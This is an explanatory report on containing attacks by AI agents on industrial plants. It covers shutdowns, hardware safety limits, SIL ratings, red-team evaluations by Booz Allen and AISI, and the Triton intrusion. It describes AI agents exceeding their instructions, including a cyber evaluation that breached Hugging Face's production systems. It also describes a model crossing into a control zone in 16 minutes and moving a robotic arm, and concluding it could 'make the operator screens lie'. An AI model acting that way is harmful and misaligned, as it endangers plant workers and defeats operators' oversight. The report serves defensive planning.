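# Containing an attack by an AI system once it has begun: automatic shutdowns, hardware limits and the protection of human life

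## What does containing an attack by an AI system mean?

Containing an attack means stopping it from doing further harm before anyone has removed the attacker or restored normal service. The term comes from computer security, where the attacker has usually been a person, but it now also has to cover AI agents. These are AI models connected to software tools so that they can carry out long tasks by themselves on other computers, including some that run machinery.

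Suppose an AI agent has a valid login to the control network of a chemical plant and is sending commands to a heated vessel. The plant's computers accept the commands because the login is genuine, and the temperature is climbing. It is too late to keep the agent out, but there are still ways to limit the harm. The vessel may have a device that cuts the heating at a fixed temperature, regardless of any commands. The staff can cancel the login or unplug the network. The operator of the computers that the agent runs on can stop it there.

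Apart from the AI, an attack of this kind is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes the example of an intruder who steals credentials from a business network and uses them to make industrial control systems shut down or destroy physical components.

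### Three ways an attack can begin

An attack here means any course of action by which an AI system damages, disables or takes over computers or machines without authority from their owner. A valid login does not supply that authority. The definition does not require a motive, and neither does the US statute that Nelson and colleagues quote, which defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or its data. Leaving out motive suits containment, because a shift crew watching a temperature rise cannot establish intent.

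In the simplest case, an attack begins when a person directs the AI to carry it out. In their conceptual study of how AI could lead to catastrophe, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that such misuse may begin with a system working as intended. Stopping one agent then leaves the person free to start another.

An outsider can also hijack an agent that someone else runs for a legitimate purpose. *SoK* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI agents that use tools, lists outsiders manipulating what an agent reads as one of the causes responders should look for. The operator of a hijacked agent is also a victim and will normally help shut it down.

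Finally, an AI system may exceed its instructions even when nobody intends an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into part of the production computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the public records, treats the case as a failure to contain a cyber evaluation, a test of what AI agents can do in computer security. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together on the response. The review notes that the companies' accounts are preliminary, are not independent of each other and do not establish a complete chain of causes. The accounts do show that an attack of this origin has occurred outside the laboratory.

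Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts cases by whether the AI system is working against the people who respond to it ("adversarial") or the trouble comes from the speed and interdependence of many systems ("accidental"). He makes this distinction because he wants circuit breakers for accidental cases and deliberate escalation for adversarial ones. An agent that has exceeded its instructions could fit either category, and responders may not learn which until they try to stop it.

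His subject is also narrower, because he adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. That expert assessment defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The agent in the chemical plant can burst the vessel without meeting that definition, as long as somebody can switch it off at modest cost.

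### Containment among the steps of incident response

Security teams traditionally divide their work into preparation, detection, containment, eradication and recovery. An earlier edition of the NIST guide drew these as a loop. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were relatively rare then, and that a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The current edition therefore spreads preparation across all of an organisation's risk management and groups containment with eradication under the heading "Respond". The old names are still useful because they distinguish jobs that are easy to confuse.

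At the chemical plant, preparation means installing a temperature cut-out and listing the people who may stop production, before any attack. Detection occurs when an operator or a program identifies the commands as wrong. Containment means stopping the heating and blocking new commands from the agent. Eradication means removing whatever would let the agent back in, such as breached accounts, malicious software and the weakness that gave it entry. Recovery means restarting production and confirming that the plant is working normally.

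An attacker may still have access after a team has contained the attack. If the crew cancels the agent's login and the vessel cools, the agent may still be running on another computer, hold a second login, or have altered a controller that nobody has checked. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on other targets without the organisation's knowledge. Gruetzemacher includes the same point in his framework. He allows an AI system to survive while contained, but wants it neutralised before anyone lifts the restrictions, because lifting them early would bring back the original threat. He argues from imagined scenarios rather than real cases, but his argument is sound and also applies to human intruders.

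Some organisations delay containment on purpose. They steer the attacker into an isolated decoy system and watch, in order to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues describe this practice and warn that the attacker may use the delay to gain more access or compromise other systems. Waiting is very hard to justify when a vessel is heating up.

Another approach is to have the agent contain itself. *AIR* (2026) proposes a framework that builds detection, containment, recovery and eradication into the agent's operating cycle. The paper acknowledges that this protection depends on well-written rules and on the quality of the agent's reasoning. That may be enough when the agent has made a mistake, but it is weak protection when an outsider has hijacked the agent, because the hijacking may have compromised the reasoning needed to recognise the incident. A kill switch, by contrast, halts a running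 system on command from outside it.

### Controllers and safe states

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the basic unit of OT, the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of a vessel. A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, carries out the correction. The loop then repeats, with each cycle taking from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer.

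Many hazardous processes have a further layer, the safety instrumented system. Its separate sensors, logic and actuators bring the process to its safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. A safe state is the condition in which a machine or process can do the least harm, such as being stopped, vented or isolated. A fail-safe design enters its safe state without a command whenever a fault occurs or a signal disappears. For example, some fuel valves need electricity to stay open, and a spring closes them if the power fails.

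Some machines have to keep running to keep people safe, such as a patient's ventilator or the cooling pump on a vessel whose contents generate their own heat. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised circuit breaker default to disconnection. That is sensible for the link between an AI system and the outside world, but it would sometimes be dangerous as a rule for machines, so somebody has to work out the safe state for each machine in advance.

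Restarting a misbehaving office computer is routine, but in operational technology (OT) a restart may be unacceptable because the process has to keep running. According to NIST's guide, OT operators often plan outages days or weeks ahead. The guide also rules out any security measure that impairs safety.

### A rough sum for the harm

All of this amounts to a trade between delay and disruption, which a simple sum can make explicit. It is an aid to thinking, with no measured constants in it, and does not come from any standard:

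**harm ≈ harm already done + rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act) + harm caused by the containment itself**

"Harm already done" covers the damage from the attacker's first commands, and detection time starts right after them. "Time to act" runs until the harm stops, which may be well after someone has pressed the shutdown button.

The figures in the chemical plant example are all invented. The attack's first commands ruin a batch worth $40,000, and after that the attack costs $5,000 a minute. The crew needs 12 minutes to notice the attack, 15 to agree to stop production and 3 to shut off the heating. The stoppage costs $60,000. The table compares this response with two others.

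| Response (all figures invented) | Minutes until the harm stops | Harm in that time | Cost of containment | Total, with the first $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew confers, then shuts off the heating | 12 + 15 + 3 = 30 | $150,000 | $60,000 | $250,000 |
| The operator has standing authority and shuts it off at once | 12 + 0 + 3 = 15 | $75,000 | $60,000 | $175,000 |
| The crew confers, then cuts only the network link; a technician resets the controller 45 minutes later | 12 + 15 + 3 + 45 = 75 | $375,000 | $10,000 | $425,000 |

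The cheapest containment gives the worst result here because it does not reach the machine. Standing authority saves $75,000 in a real attack, but each false trigger (a containment action taken when there is no attack) costs $60,000. Standing authority therefore loses money once there are more than five false triggers for every four real attacks, and a single plant may go years without a real attack.

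Money is the wrong measure for injuries, though, and a plant should record them separately. The sum is also accurate only if harm accrues at a steady rate, and with physical equipment it often does not. The vessel might tolerate overheating for 20 minutes and then burst, in which case the 15-minute response would prevent the rupture and the 30-minute response would come too late. The time available depends on the speed of the attack as well as on the equipment.

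Containing an attack can itself cause serious harm. NIST's guide describes how the failure of one communications link in an electricity grid could leave operators without monitoring or control, take a large generating unit offline and set off cascading blackouts that reach refineries and water treatment plants. The guide doesn't specify what causes the failure, but a defender who deliberately cut the same link to shut out an attacker would run the same risk.

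### Where containment can act

Containment can act on the target machine, on the path that leads to it, or on the computing resources that the AI itself needs.

A safety instrumented system or a mechanical limit at the target machine responds to physical conditions such as temperature. It does not need to identify who sent a command or recognise that an attack is under way, so detection and decision can take almost no time. However, its protection is narrow. A temperature cut-out, for example, protects one vessel from overheating but does not stop the agent from trying another machine.

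Defenders can contain an attack along its path by taking away the agent's means of reaching its targets. *SoK* recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic and freezing its queued tasks. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software take some steps of this kind automatically, such as moving an infected computer to an isolated network. They also suggest authorising internet and cloud providers to do the same for certain kinds of attack. A single block can protect many machines at once, but it works only if the defenders have found every route, and it can also stop legitimate traffic.

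The AI's computing resources range from a single running program to the data centre and its electricity. Cutting them off stops the AI's activity against every target at once, which neither of the other approaches can do. But the operator of the plant under attack rarely owns those computers, and must find out where the AI is running and persuade somebody else to act, which slows the response. Gruetzemacher emphasises this approach most. He lists the infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate at global scale (data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power) and treats cutting it off as the core of containment. He admits that authorities may be unable to identify the right systems, and that disruption may then have to be indiscriminate. The last term of the sum could then exceed all the others.

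### Why switching off the AI may not stop the machine

Suppose the AI's operator shuts the agent down within a minute, but the agent has already sent the vessel's controller a temperature set point that is 40 degrees too high. The controller has stored that value and, without any further message from the agent, keeps comparing the temperature with it and opening the steam valve, as it would if a human engineer had entered it. NIST describes field devices that in most cases have local programming and can act without direct instructions from the control centre. Engineers build them this way so that a broken cable does not halt a pipeline, but it also means that a bad command can stay in effect after the agent that sent it has been shut down.

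Even correcting the set point may come too late. A heavy rotor keeps spinning after its motor stops, and a chemical reaction past a certain temperature can heat itself. At that stage only something physical will help, such as a brake, a vent or more cooling.

If an outsider hijacks the plant's own agent, switching it off also stops it from controlling the processes it was meant to run. NIST advises designing plants to step down from full automation to operation with more human involvement, and then to fully manual operation. A plant can't do this if it no longer has manual controls or staff who can use them.

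The order of the steps matters too. Cutting the network first may leave both the crew and the agent unable to see what the plant is doing. NIST lists this "loss of view" as a possible result of blocked traffic on an OT network. At the chemical plant, the crew would do better to shut off the steam at the vessel, read the temperature from a gauge that does not depend on the network, and cancel the login while the vessel cools. Many OT sites have nobody present to do this. For those sites, NIST suggests considering remote shutdown or disconnection as part of the design, but reaching the safe state may then depend on the same kind of network link that the attacker is already using.

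## How quickly can an AI-run attack reach physical equipment?

The rough calculation of an attack's harm counts time from the attacker's first harmful commands. Before that, an attacker from outside must cross the network from its point of entry to the machinery, which gives defenders time to notice and stop it before it damages anything. In one laboratory run published in October 2026, an AI model crossed such a network in just over 16 minutes. Two months later, newer models needed many hours to take over a better defended office network. Attackers also interfered with real machinery during 2026, mostly without any public sign that AI had helped them.

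### The Booz Allen tests

The 16-minute figure comes from tests that Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, published on 6 October 2026. The firm ran them in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, on a testbed that stood in for a manufacturing plant. According to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, a Help Net Security news report, the testbed contained hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It also had a SCADA platform, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant. The network had corporate, intermediate and production zones. Plants use such zones so that an intruder in the office computers must still get past barriers to reach a controller.

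Booz Allen gave the models the boundaries of the networks in scope and some general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment. The models had to map the network, find weaknesses and move from one zone to the next. They reached all eight objectives the company had set.

Help Net Security reports that one model needed just over 16 minutes to get through the perimeter and begin acting in the control zone. In a separate test, a model found a robotic arm, took administrative control of it, mapped its protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it, all within minutes. The 16 minutes therefore does not measure how long an attack takes to get through the perimeter and move a machine, and it comes from a single run, which may have been unusually quick.

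A person had to approve every exploit (the use of a weakness to break in) and every action with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the tests. It is hard to judge how this rule affected the timing. An unsupervised model might have been faster because it would not have had to wait for approval. But the approver may have rejected steps that would have failed or damaged the equipment, and a model without that check might have broken something early and been detected.

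In one test, a model tried to alter the operators' display but changed a version that the control room was not using, so the screens did not change. It then identified the right version, revised its work and took over the whole display. It also found a single gateway with live connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable logic controller (PLC) it had identified. It concluded that from this gateway it could send commands to the controllers and at the same time "make the operator screens lie."

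Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece on what such intrusions could do to trade, points out that the model inferred this last ability and did not deceive a real operator with false measurements. The possibility still matters for containment because, if the screens at the chemical plant had shown a steady temperature, the crew would have had to rely on a gauge or alarm independent of the network.

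Booz Allen calls its results preliminary, and there are several reasons for caution. It used two advanced models from leading developers but declined to name them, as InfoCom reports, citing The Register. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests with the same models or tell who has access to them. The company also chose both the objectives and the environment, so the score of eight out of eight partly reflects how hard it made the objectives. Eurasia Review notes that independent replication would be needed to establish how broadly the results apply. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises its services to owners of industrial plants. The results are still good evidence that such a fast crossing is possible, but they tell us little about how often it would succeed in a working factory.

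### What slowed the models down

Some of the testbed's defences worked. Firewalls, barriers between network zones and security software on individual computers delayed the models, blocked some of their actions or flagged unusual activity. At the machinery itself, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a setting that reserves control for someone at the machine blocked a remote attempt to start a motor.

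These obstacles gained time, but the models often switched methods or found another route. Nobody has published how many minutes each defence added, which a plant would need to know to choose between them. The local setting looks the most promising because it treats every remote start the same way, whether the login is genuine or stolen, and so does not depend on recognising an attacker. However, the evidence for it here comes from only one motor in one run.

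The controller's rejection of remote stop commands is harder to count as a success. It protects the plant from an attacker who wants to halt production, but it would also block a defender trying to stop the machine from another building. Whether it helps depends on whether the machine is safer stopped than running, and whether somebody is close enough to stop it by hand.

The models also became harder to detect as they got closer to the equipment. InfoCom reports that they were less visible once they were using connections the plant already trusted and the ordinary commands of its devices. Security software looks for things that do not belong on a network, and at that stage there was little for it to find. Booz Allen therefore recommends watching for changes to controllers and industrial operations, as well as separating networks more strictly, limiting remote access and removing default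 passwords. It also advises plants to keep tested backups of their controller logic and to practise restoring them, which helps with recovery but does not stop an attack in progress.

### The UK tests: Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has its own simulated industrial attack, called "Cooling Tower". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI ran the simulation in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that this does not necessarily show the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck earlier in the simulation, on the ordinary computers.

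The warning was justified in May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. Reports that no model had finished the simulation were correct in April but out of date a few weeks later, although no new model had been released.

Cooling Tower was an easier target than most plants should be. The attacker started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI states that its evidence does not show how such abilities would carry over to defended systems in the real world. It also reported how often the model succeeded but not how many hours it took, so the result adds nothing to Booz Allen's timing. However, AISI is a second organisation that has watched an AI system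 complete an attack on simulated industrial controls, and it named the model and has nothing to sell.

The closest evidence on how long an attack takes against stronger defences comes from a simulated office network with no industrial equipment. AISI built the simulation, "Zero Energy", with SpecterOps, a US security company, and planted no route for an attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI released in December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times'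 *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its quickest run.

The Zero Energy network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve on these results.

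The ratio of 15.4 hours to 16 minutes does not measure the value of good security, because the networks, goals and models were all different. But the type of work required plausibly explains part of the gap. In the Booz Allen tests, the models mostly used methods that a skilled engineer would already have known. In Zero Energy, they had to do original research, forming and testing hypotheses, before they could get any further. Removing the well-known weaknesses from a plant's network should force an attacker to do this slower research.

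### Attacks outside the laboratory

In the clearest case of AI use against a real utility, an intruder in January 2026 used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, against several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in Monterrey. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, published its investigation in May. The AI had mapped the organisations' networks and singled out a management interface at the water utility as a possible route to the equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

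The public therefore knows about the AI's role from a private investigator. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense*, a webinar page, calls the intrusion AI-assisted, which is fair because a person directed the attack and the AI invented no new way of breaking in. The AI reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed to find an industrial target and plan how to approach it. Booz Allen found signs of the same effect in its tests.

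Other attacks in 2026 did have physical results. Help Net Security's report on the Booz Allen tests lists disruptions at US water and wastewater utilities and an outage at a British gas-turbine plant, all within about six months. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions a recent French case in which hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration.

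| Target | Physical result | Evidence of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Mexico | None known | Dragos's investigation found that the intruder used commercial AI |
| Water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states | Loss of water pressure and flooding | None public, according to Help Net Security |
| Gas-turbine plant in the UK | Four days offline | None public, according to Help Net Security |
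| Supermarket refrigeration in France | Spoiled food and fires | Yeni Şafak mentions none |

In these cases, the attacks that disrupted equipment have no public link to AI, and the one attack with a known link to AI disrupted no equipment. This is limited reassurance, because a command to a pump looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and investigators may be unable to tell from the plant's own records whether AI was involved. The cases also show that some utilities are vulnerable to attackers who may have had no AI. A model that can get through a hardened network adds little to the danger for those utilities, but a cheaper model that lets many more people attack easy targets could add a lot.

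### How much time a human responder has

Suppose an alarm sounds when an attacker breaks through the perimeter, and staff need 45 minutes (an invented figure) to approve a response. If the attacker takes 16 minutes to get from the perimeter to the control zone, the approval comes 29 minutes after the attacker arrives. If the attacker takes 15.4 hours, as in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, the approval comes more than 14 hours before the attacker arrives.

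Real organisations will be quicker or slower than that. In sixteen minutes, someone on shift has time to disconnect a link or switch a machine to local control if they already have permission. They probably don't have time to find a manager at night, explain an ambiguous alarm and get agreement to stop production.

Both calculations also assume that the alarm sounds at the start and that somebody believes it. If the first sign of trouble is a machine behaving strangely, the attacker has already made the crossing and the warning time is gone. The crew then has only as long as the equipment can tolerate the bad commands. The crew at the chemical plant might still have been conferring when the vessel burst. A faster crossing would make no difference to them, because they were not watching the network.

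Plant operators should not treat any of these times as fixed. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and another model then exceeded that trend. The estimate measures how demanding a task the models can complete, not how fast they work, so it does not imply that the crossing will become shorter. But it suggests that next year's models may be able to get through a network that stops today's models.

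### What an attacker still has to know about the machinery

An attacker who gains access to a controller still has to know what it does and which command would cause physical harm. Working this out used to take specialists who understood the particular industry, and there is some evidence that models still fall short here.

Frenos, another industrial cybersecurity company, tested how well ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems. It ran 16,980 tests, of which 2,520 asked for a complete plan. According to Yeni Şafak, the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among models whose files anyone can download, the best non-US model managed 36.2% and the best US model 5.2%. But models sometimes left out critical operational steps or assumed access that they did not have, so a plan that looks convincing may fail in practice. Frenos also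 supplied the information the models worked from, and stressed that it had not shown that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

The Booz Allen tests suggest that part of this gap is closing. Without any engineering documents, a model identified a protective relay, a device that trips electrical breakers when it senses a fault. It flagged the relay as critical to safety and worked out how an attacker might take control of it under the right conditions. The model that moved the robotic arm also found the arm's limits of movement on its own. Models can now often discover from the network what a device is and which commands it accepts.

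Other facts may never appear on a network. The temperature cut-out on the chemical plant's vessel, for example, may have no connection to anything an agent can read. An agent could raise the set point and find that the vessel stopped getting hotter. According to InfoCom, the consequences of an attack on a real plant would depend on the plant's layout, equipment and mechanical safeguards, and on the attacker's access. An attacker probably has to understand all of these to destroy a particular machine on purpose, but stopping a plant or flooding a site can take much less knowledge.

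An attacker can do some kinds of harm with hardly any knowledge of the machinery. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical factory that discovers an intruder in the system controlling its production line. The machines are intact, but nobody can be sure that the recorded temperatures, pressures and inspection results are accurate, so the customer may refuse the goods. The article recommends that manufacturers keep independent measurements of production and agree with buyers beforehand on how to quarantine doubtful batches.

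An attacker's ignorance of the machinery also protects people only from deliberate harm. An AI agent that has exceeded its instructions may not be trying to cause damage, but it could injure a technician standing beside a robotic arm by moving the arm without being able to predict the effect. In the Booz Allen laboratory, a person had to approve the arm's movement first.

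## Which hardware limits stop a compromised plant from damaging itself?

An attacker who reaches a plant's controllers can send them harmful commands, but several limits usually keep those commands from bursting a vessel. Some are software settings that the same attacker can change, while others are springs, fuses and wires that no message can alter. Engineers arrange these limits in layers, each acting if the process gets past the one before. They rate one layer, the safety instrumented system, by how likely it is to fail when needed. The ratings are based on failures that happen by chance, but an attacker can cause failures deliberately, as a US laboratory test in 2007 and an intrusion at a Saudi refinery in 2017 showed.

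### From the controller to the relief valve

Suppose the vessel at the chemical plant normally runs at 140 °C and the agent has entered a set point of 180 °C. (The temperatures in this example are invented.) Suppose also that the agent can send any command over the network and reprogram any device that accepts programs remotely, but has nobody inside the plant to turn a key or close a valve by hand.

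The first limit is in the controller, which an engineer can program to reject any set point above 145 °C. This stops typing errors and crude attacks, but not this agent, because the limit is a stored number that the agent can raise. Attackers have already reached real controllers from outside. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* describes a campaign in the summer of 2026 against water utilities with controllers open to the public internet in more than a dozen US states. Several utilities could no longer view the equipment connected to those controllers, and some of that equipment shut down.

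At 150 °C an alarm sounds in the control room. The alarm does not change the process, so it helps only if an operator hears it, believes it and acts. The agent can silence an alarm that passes through the plant's network, or raise its threshold, but it cannot silence a bell wired directly to a dedicated temperature switch. Some intruders already collect the information they would need to tamper with networked alarms. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports Dragos's finding that several groups now copy alarm data and configuration files and study how to disrupt physical processes.

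At 160 °C the safety instrumented system closes a separate steam valve. E&E News, an energy news service, compares such equipment to a household electrical breaker because it acts without human approval. Reprogramming the ordinary controller does not disable the safety system, because the two are separate.

The agent may be able to reprogram the safety controller as well if engineers program it from a workstation that is also on the plant's network. It cannot reach the controller if there is no route from that network. Plants have a reason to connect the two, since other programs use the safety system's readings. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends doing this through a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the safety network but not in.

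At about 170 °C the pressure in the vessel opens a relief valve. A spring holds this valve shut, a technician sets the spring by hand, and the valve opens when the pressure overcomes it. Other protective devices work without software in a similar way:

- A mechanical overspeed trip has a weight on a rotating shaft. Above a certain speed the weight swings outward and releases a latch, which shuts off the fuel or steam.
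- A fuse contains a metal strip that melts when too much current flows through it.
- A hardwired interlock puts a switch directly into a machine's power or control circuit. If a guard door is open, for example, the circuit is broken and the motor cannot start. Emergency stops on robots often use similar wiring.

The agent cannot change any of these devices from the network, but it can still cause harm that they don't prevent. Engineers size a relief valve for the worst case they have foreseen, and an attacker might create a worse one. The valve also releases gas, which can endanger people nearby if it is toxic. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a MITRE analysis of the Saudi intrusion, therefore includes dikes around hazardous material and remote sites for dangerous processes among its physical barriers. It also suggests building safety logic from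 relays (electrically operated switches) to reduce the risk of a cyberattack.

Many machines also have a key switch that sets them to local or remote control. Help Net Security reported that in one of the Booz Allen runs, a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. If turning the key physically breaks the circuit that carries remote start commands, no program can restore it. But if the controller's software only reads the key's position, an attacker who has altered that software can override the key. Chemical Facility Security News (2018), a blog on chemical plant security, raised this problem after the Saudi intrusion, in which the malware could get around a key switch.

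A plant can also wire the switch to block remote starts but still allow remote stops, which suits any machine that is safer stopped than running.

### How engineers rate a safety function

A safety function is one protective job, such as closing the steam valve at 160 °C. It may not be needed for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes two kinds of failure in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. A safe failure may shut the plant down for no reason, which everybody notices. A dangerous failure, such as a valve stuck open, may prevent the function from working, and staff may not discover it until they test the function or need it.

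Engineers call each occasion when the function has to act a demand. They rate the function by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), for which HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a simple approximation:

**average PFD ≈ (dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval) / 2**

Staff run a proof test at regular intervals to check that the function still works. Just after a successful test, the probability of a hidden failure is close to zero. It then rises almost in a straight line until the next test, when it is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the interval. The average over the interval is half that value, which is why the formula divides by two.

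Suppose the steam valve suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every 57 years, and staff test it once a year. A year has 8,760 hours:

(2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760) / 2 = 0.00876, or about 0.0088

The valve would therefore fail on about one demand in 114. The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts such results into safety integrity levels (SILs). *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of training slides, lists them as follows:

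| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The result of 0.0088 is just within the range for SIL 2. If the plant tested the valve every two years, the figure would double to 0.0175, which is in the range for SIL 1. HSE adds the probabilities for the sensor, the logic and the valve, so the sensor and logic can contribute only about 0.0012 between them if the whole function is to stay in SIL 2. To be rated SIL 2, the function must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design the system.

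Testing helps only with failures that a test can reveal. In an HSE example, staff can fully test a valve only once every four years, when the plant shuts down. The valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.032. Moving it part of the way every three months cuts this to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because some faults show up only in the full test. An intruder's change to the safety controller could also escape testing, since an ordinary proof test looks for stuck valves and broken sensors.

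### Why the rating fails during an attack

HSE restricts the formula to functions that face at most one demand a year and at most two per proof test. If the vessel overheats by accident once in ten years, we would expect it to overheat and the steam valve also to fail 0.1 × 0.0088 = 0.00088 times a year, or about once in 1,100 years.

An attacker can create demands much more often. If the agent overheated the vessel every day, there would be an accident about once in 57 years, which is 20 times as often as before. The valve breaks about once in 57 years, and the next demand after that causes the accident. Multiplying 365 by 0.0088 to get about three accidents a year would be wrong, because the valve does not have a new chance of breaking with each demand. In practice the crew would notice that the heating kept shutting off long before the valve broke.

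The danger is much greater if the agent can disable the safety function first and overheat the vessel afterwards. The probability of failure is then 1, however reliable the parts are. Before an attack, an owner doesn't know whether the intruder will get that far. If *p* is the probability that an intruder can disable the function, the PFD during an attack becomes:

**PFD during an attack = p + (1 − p) × 0.0088**

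If one intruder in five succeeds (*p* = 0.2), the probability of failure on demand is about 0.21, which is too high even for SIL 1. To stay within SIL 2, fewer than about one in 800 must succeed. Nobody can estimate *p* that precisely, because it depends on who attacks and with which tools, and it can jump when a new AI model comes out.

The next table adds an independent mechanical device, a relief valve with an invented PFD of 0.01, and shows the probability that both protections fail when the vessel overheats.

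| Situation | Safety function fails | Pressure relief fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel overheats by accident | 0.0088 | 0.01 | 1 in 11,400 |
| An attack in which one intruder in five can disable the safety function | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1 in 480 |
| The intruder has disabled the safety function | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| The intruder has disabled the safety function and a motor-driven vent, used instead of a relief valve, on the same network | 1 | 1 | Certain |

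In the last row, one intrusion defeats both protections, which is a common-cause failure. The spring-loaded valve keeps its rating because the intruder cannot reach it. Multiplying the two probabilities is still justified only if nothing else, such as corrosion or a maintenance crew that skips both tests, can disable both devices. The valve must also be large enough to relieve whatever pressure the attacker can create in the vessel.

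### Triton: an intrusion into a safety system

In 2017, intruders gained control of safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Their malware became known as Triton, after Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the events from public reports.

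The intruders were in the company's office network by May. On 2 June one safety controller tripped, and the refinery stopped for seven days. Engineers attributed this to a mechanical fault. On the evening of 4 August six safety controllers tripped and the refinery stopped again, this time for ten days, but the attack did no physical damage.

The intruders probably did not want either shutdown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that a Russian government programmer and others designed Triton to disable the safety systems while everything appeared normal, but that a fault then caused the two emergency shutdowns. No court has tested these allegations, though sources told E&E News much the same about the August shutdown. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the Saudi investigation, said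 the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and an explosion.

The controllers contain redundant processors that check one another's programs. Idaho National Laboratory reports that this check failed during the Triton attack and the controllers went into their safe state. Jeffries and colleagues credit the controllers' internal protections, while the FBI attributes the detected anomaly to bugs in the malware. Both explanations can be true, but if the FBI is right, a corrected version might have passed the check. Jeffries and colleagues add that researchers have since confirmed the malware's capability in test environments. Triton is therefore good evidence that a fail-safe design can stop a flawed attack, but not that it would stop a better one. Counting on an attacker's mistakes is riskier when AI models can correct their own failed attempts, as they did in the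 Booz Allen tests.

The cost of the August shutdown is uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. But E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, so ten days without any production should have cost around $250 million. The lower figure fits better with E&E News's description of only part of the complex going offline.

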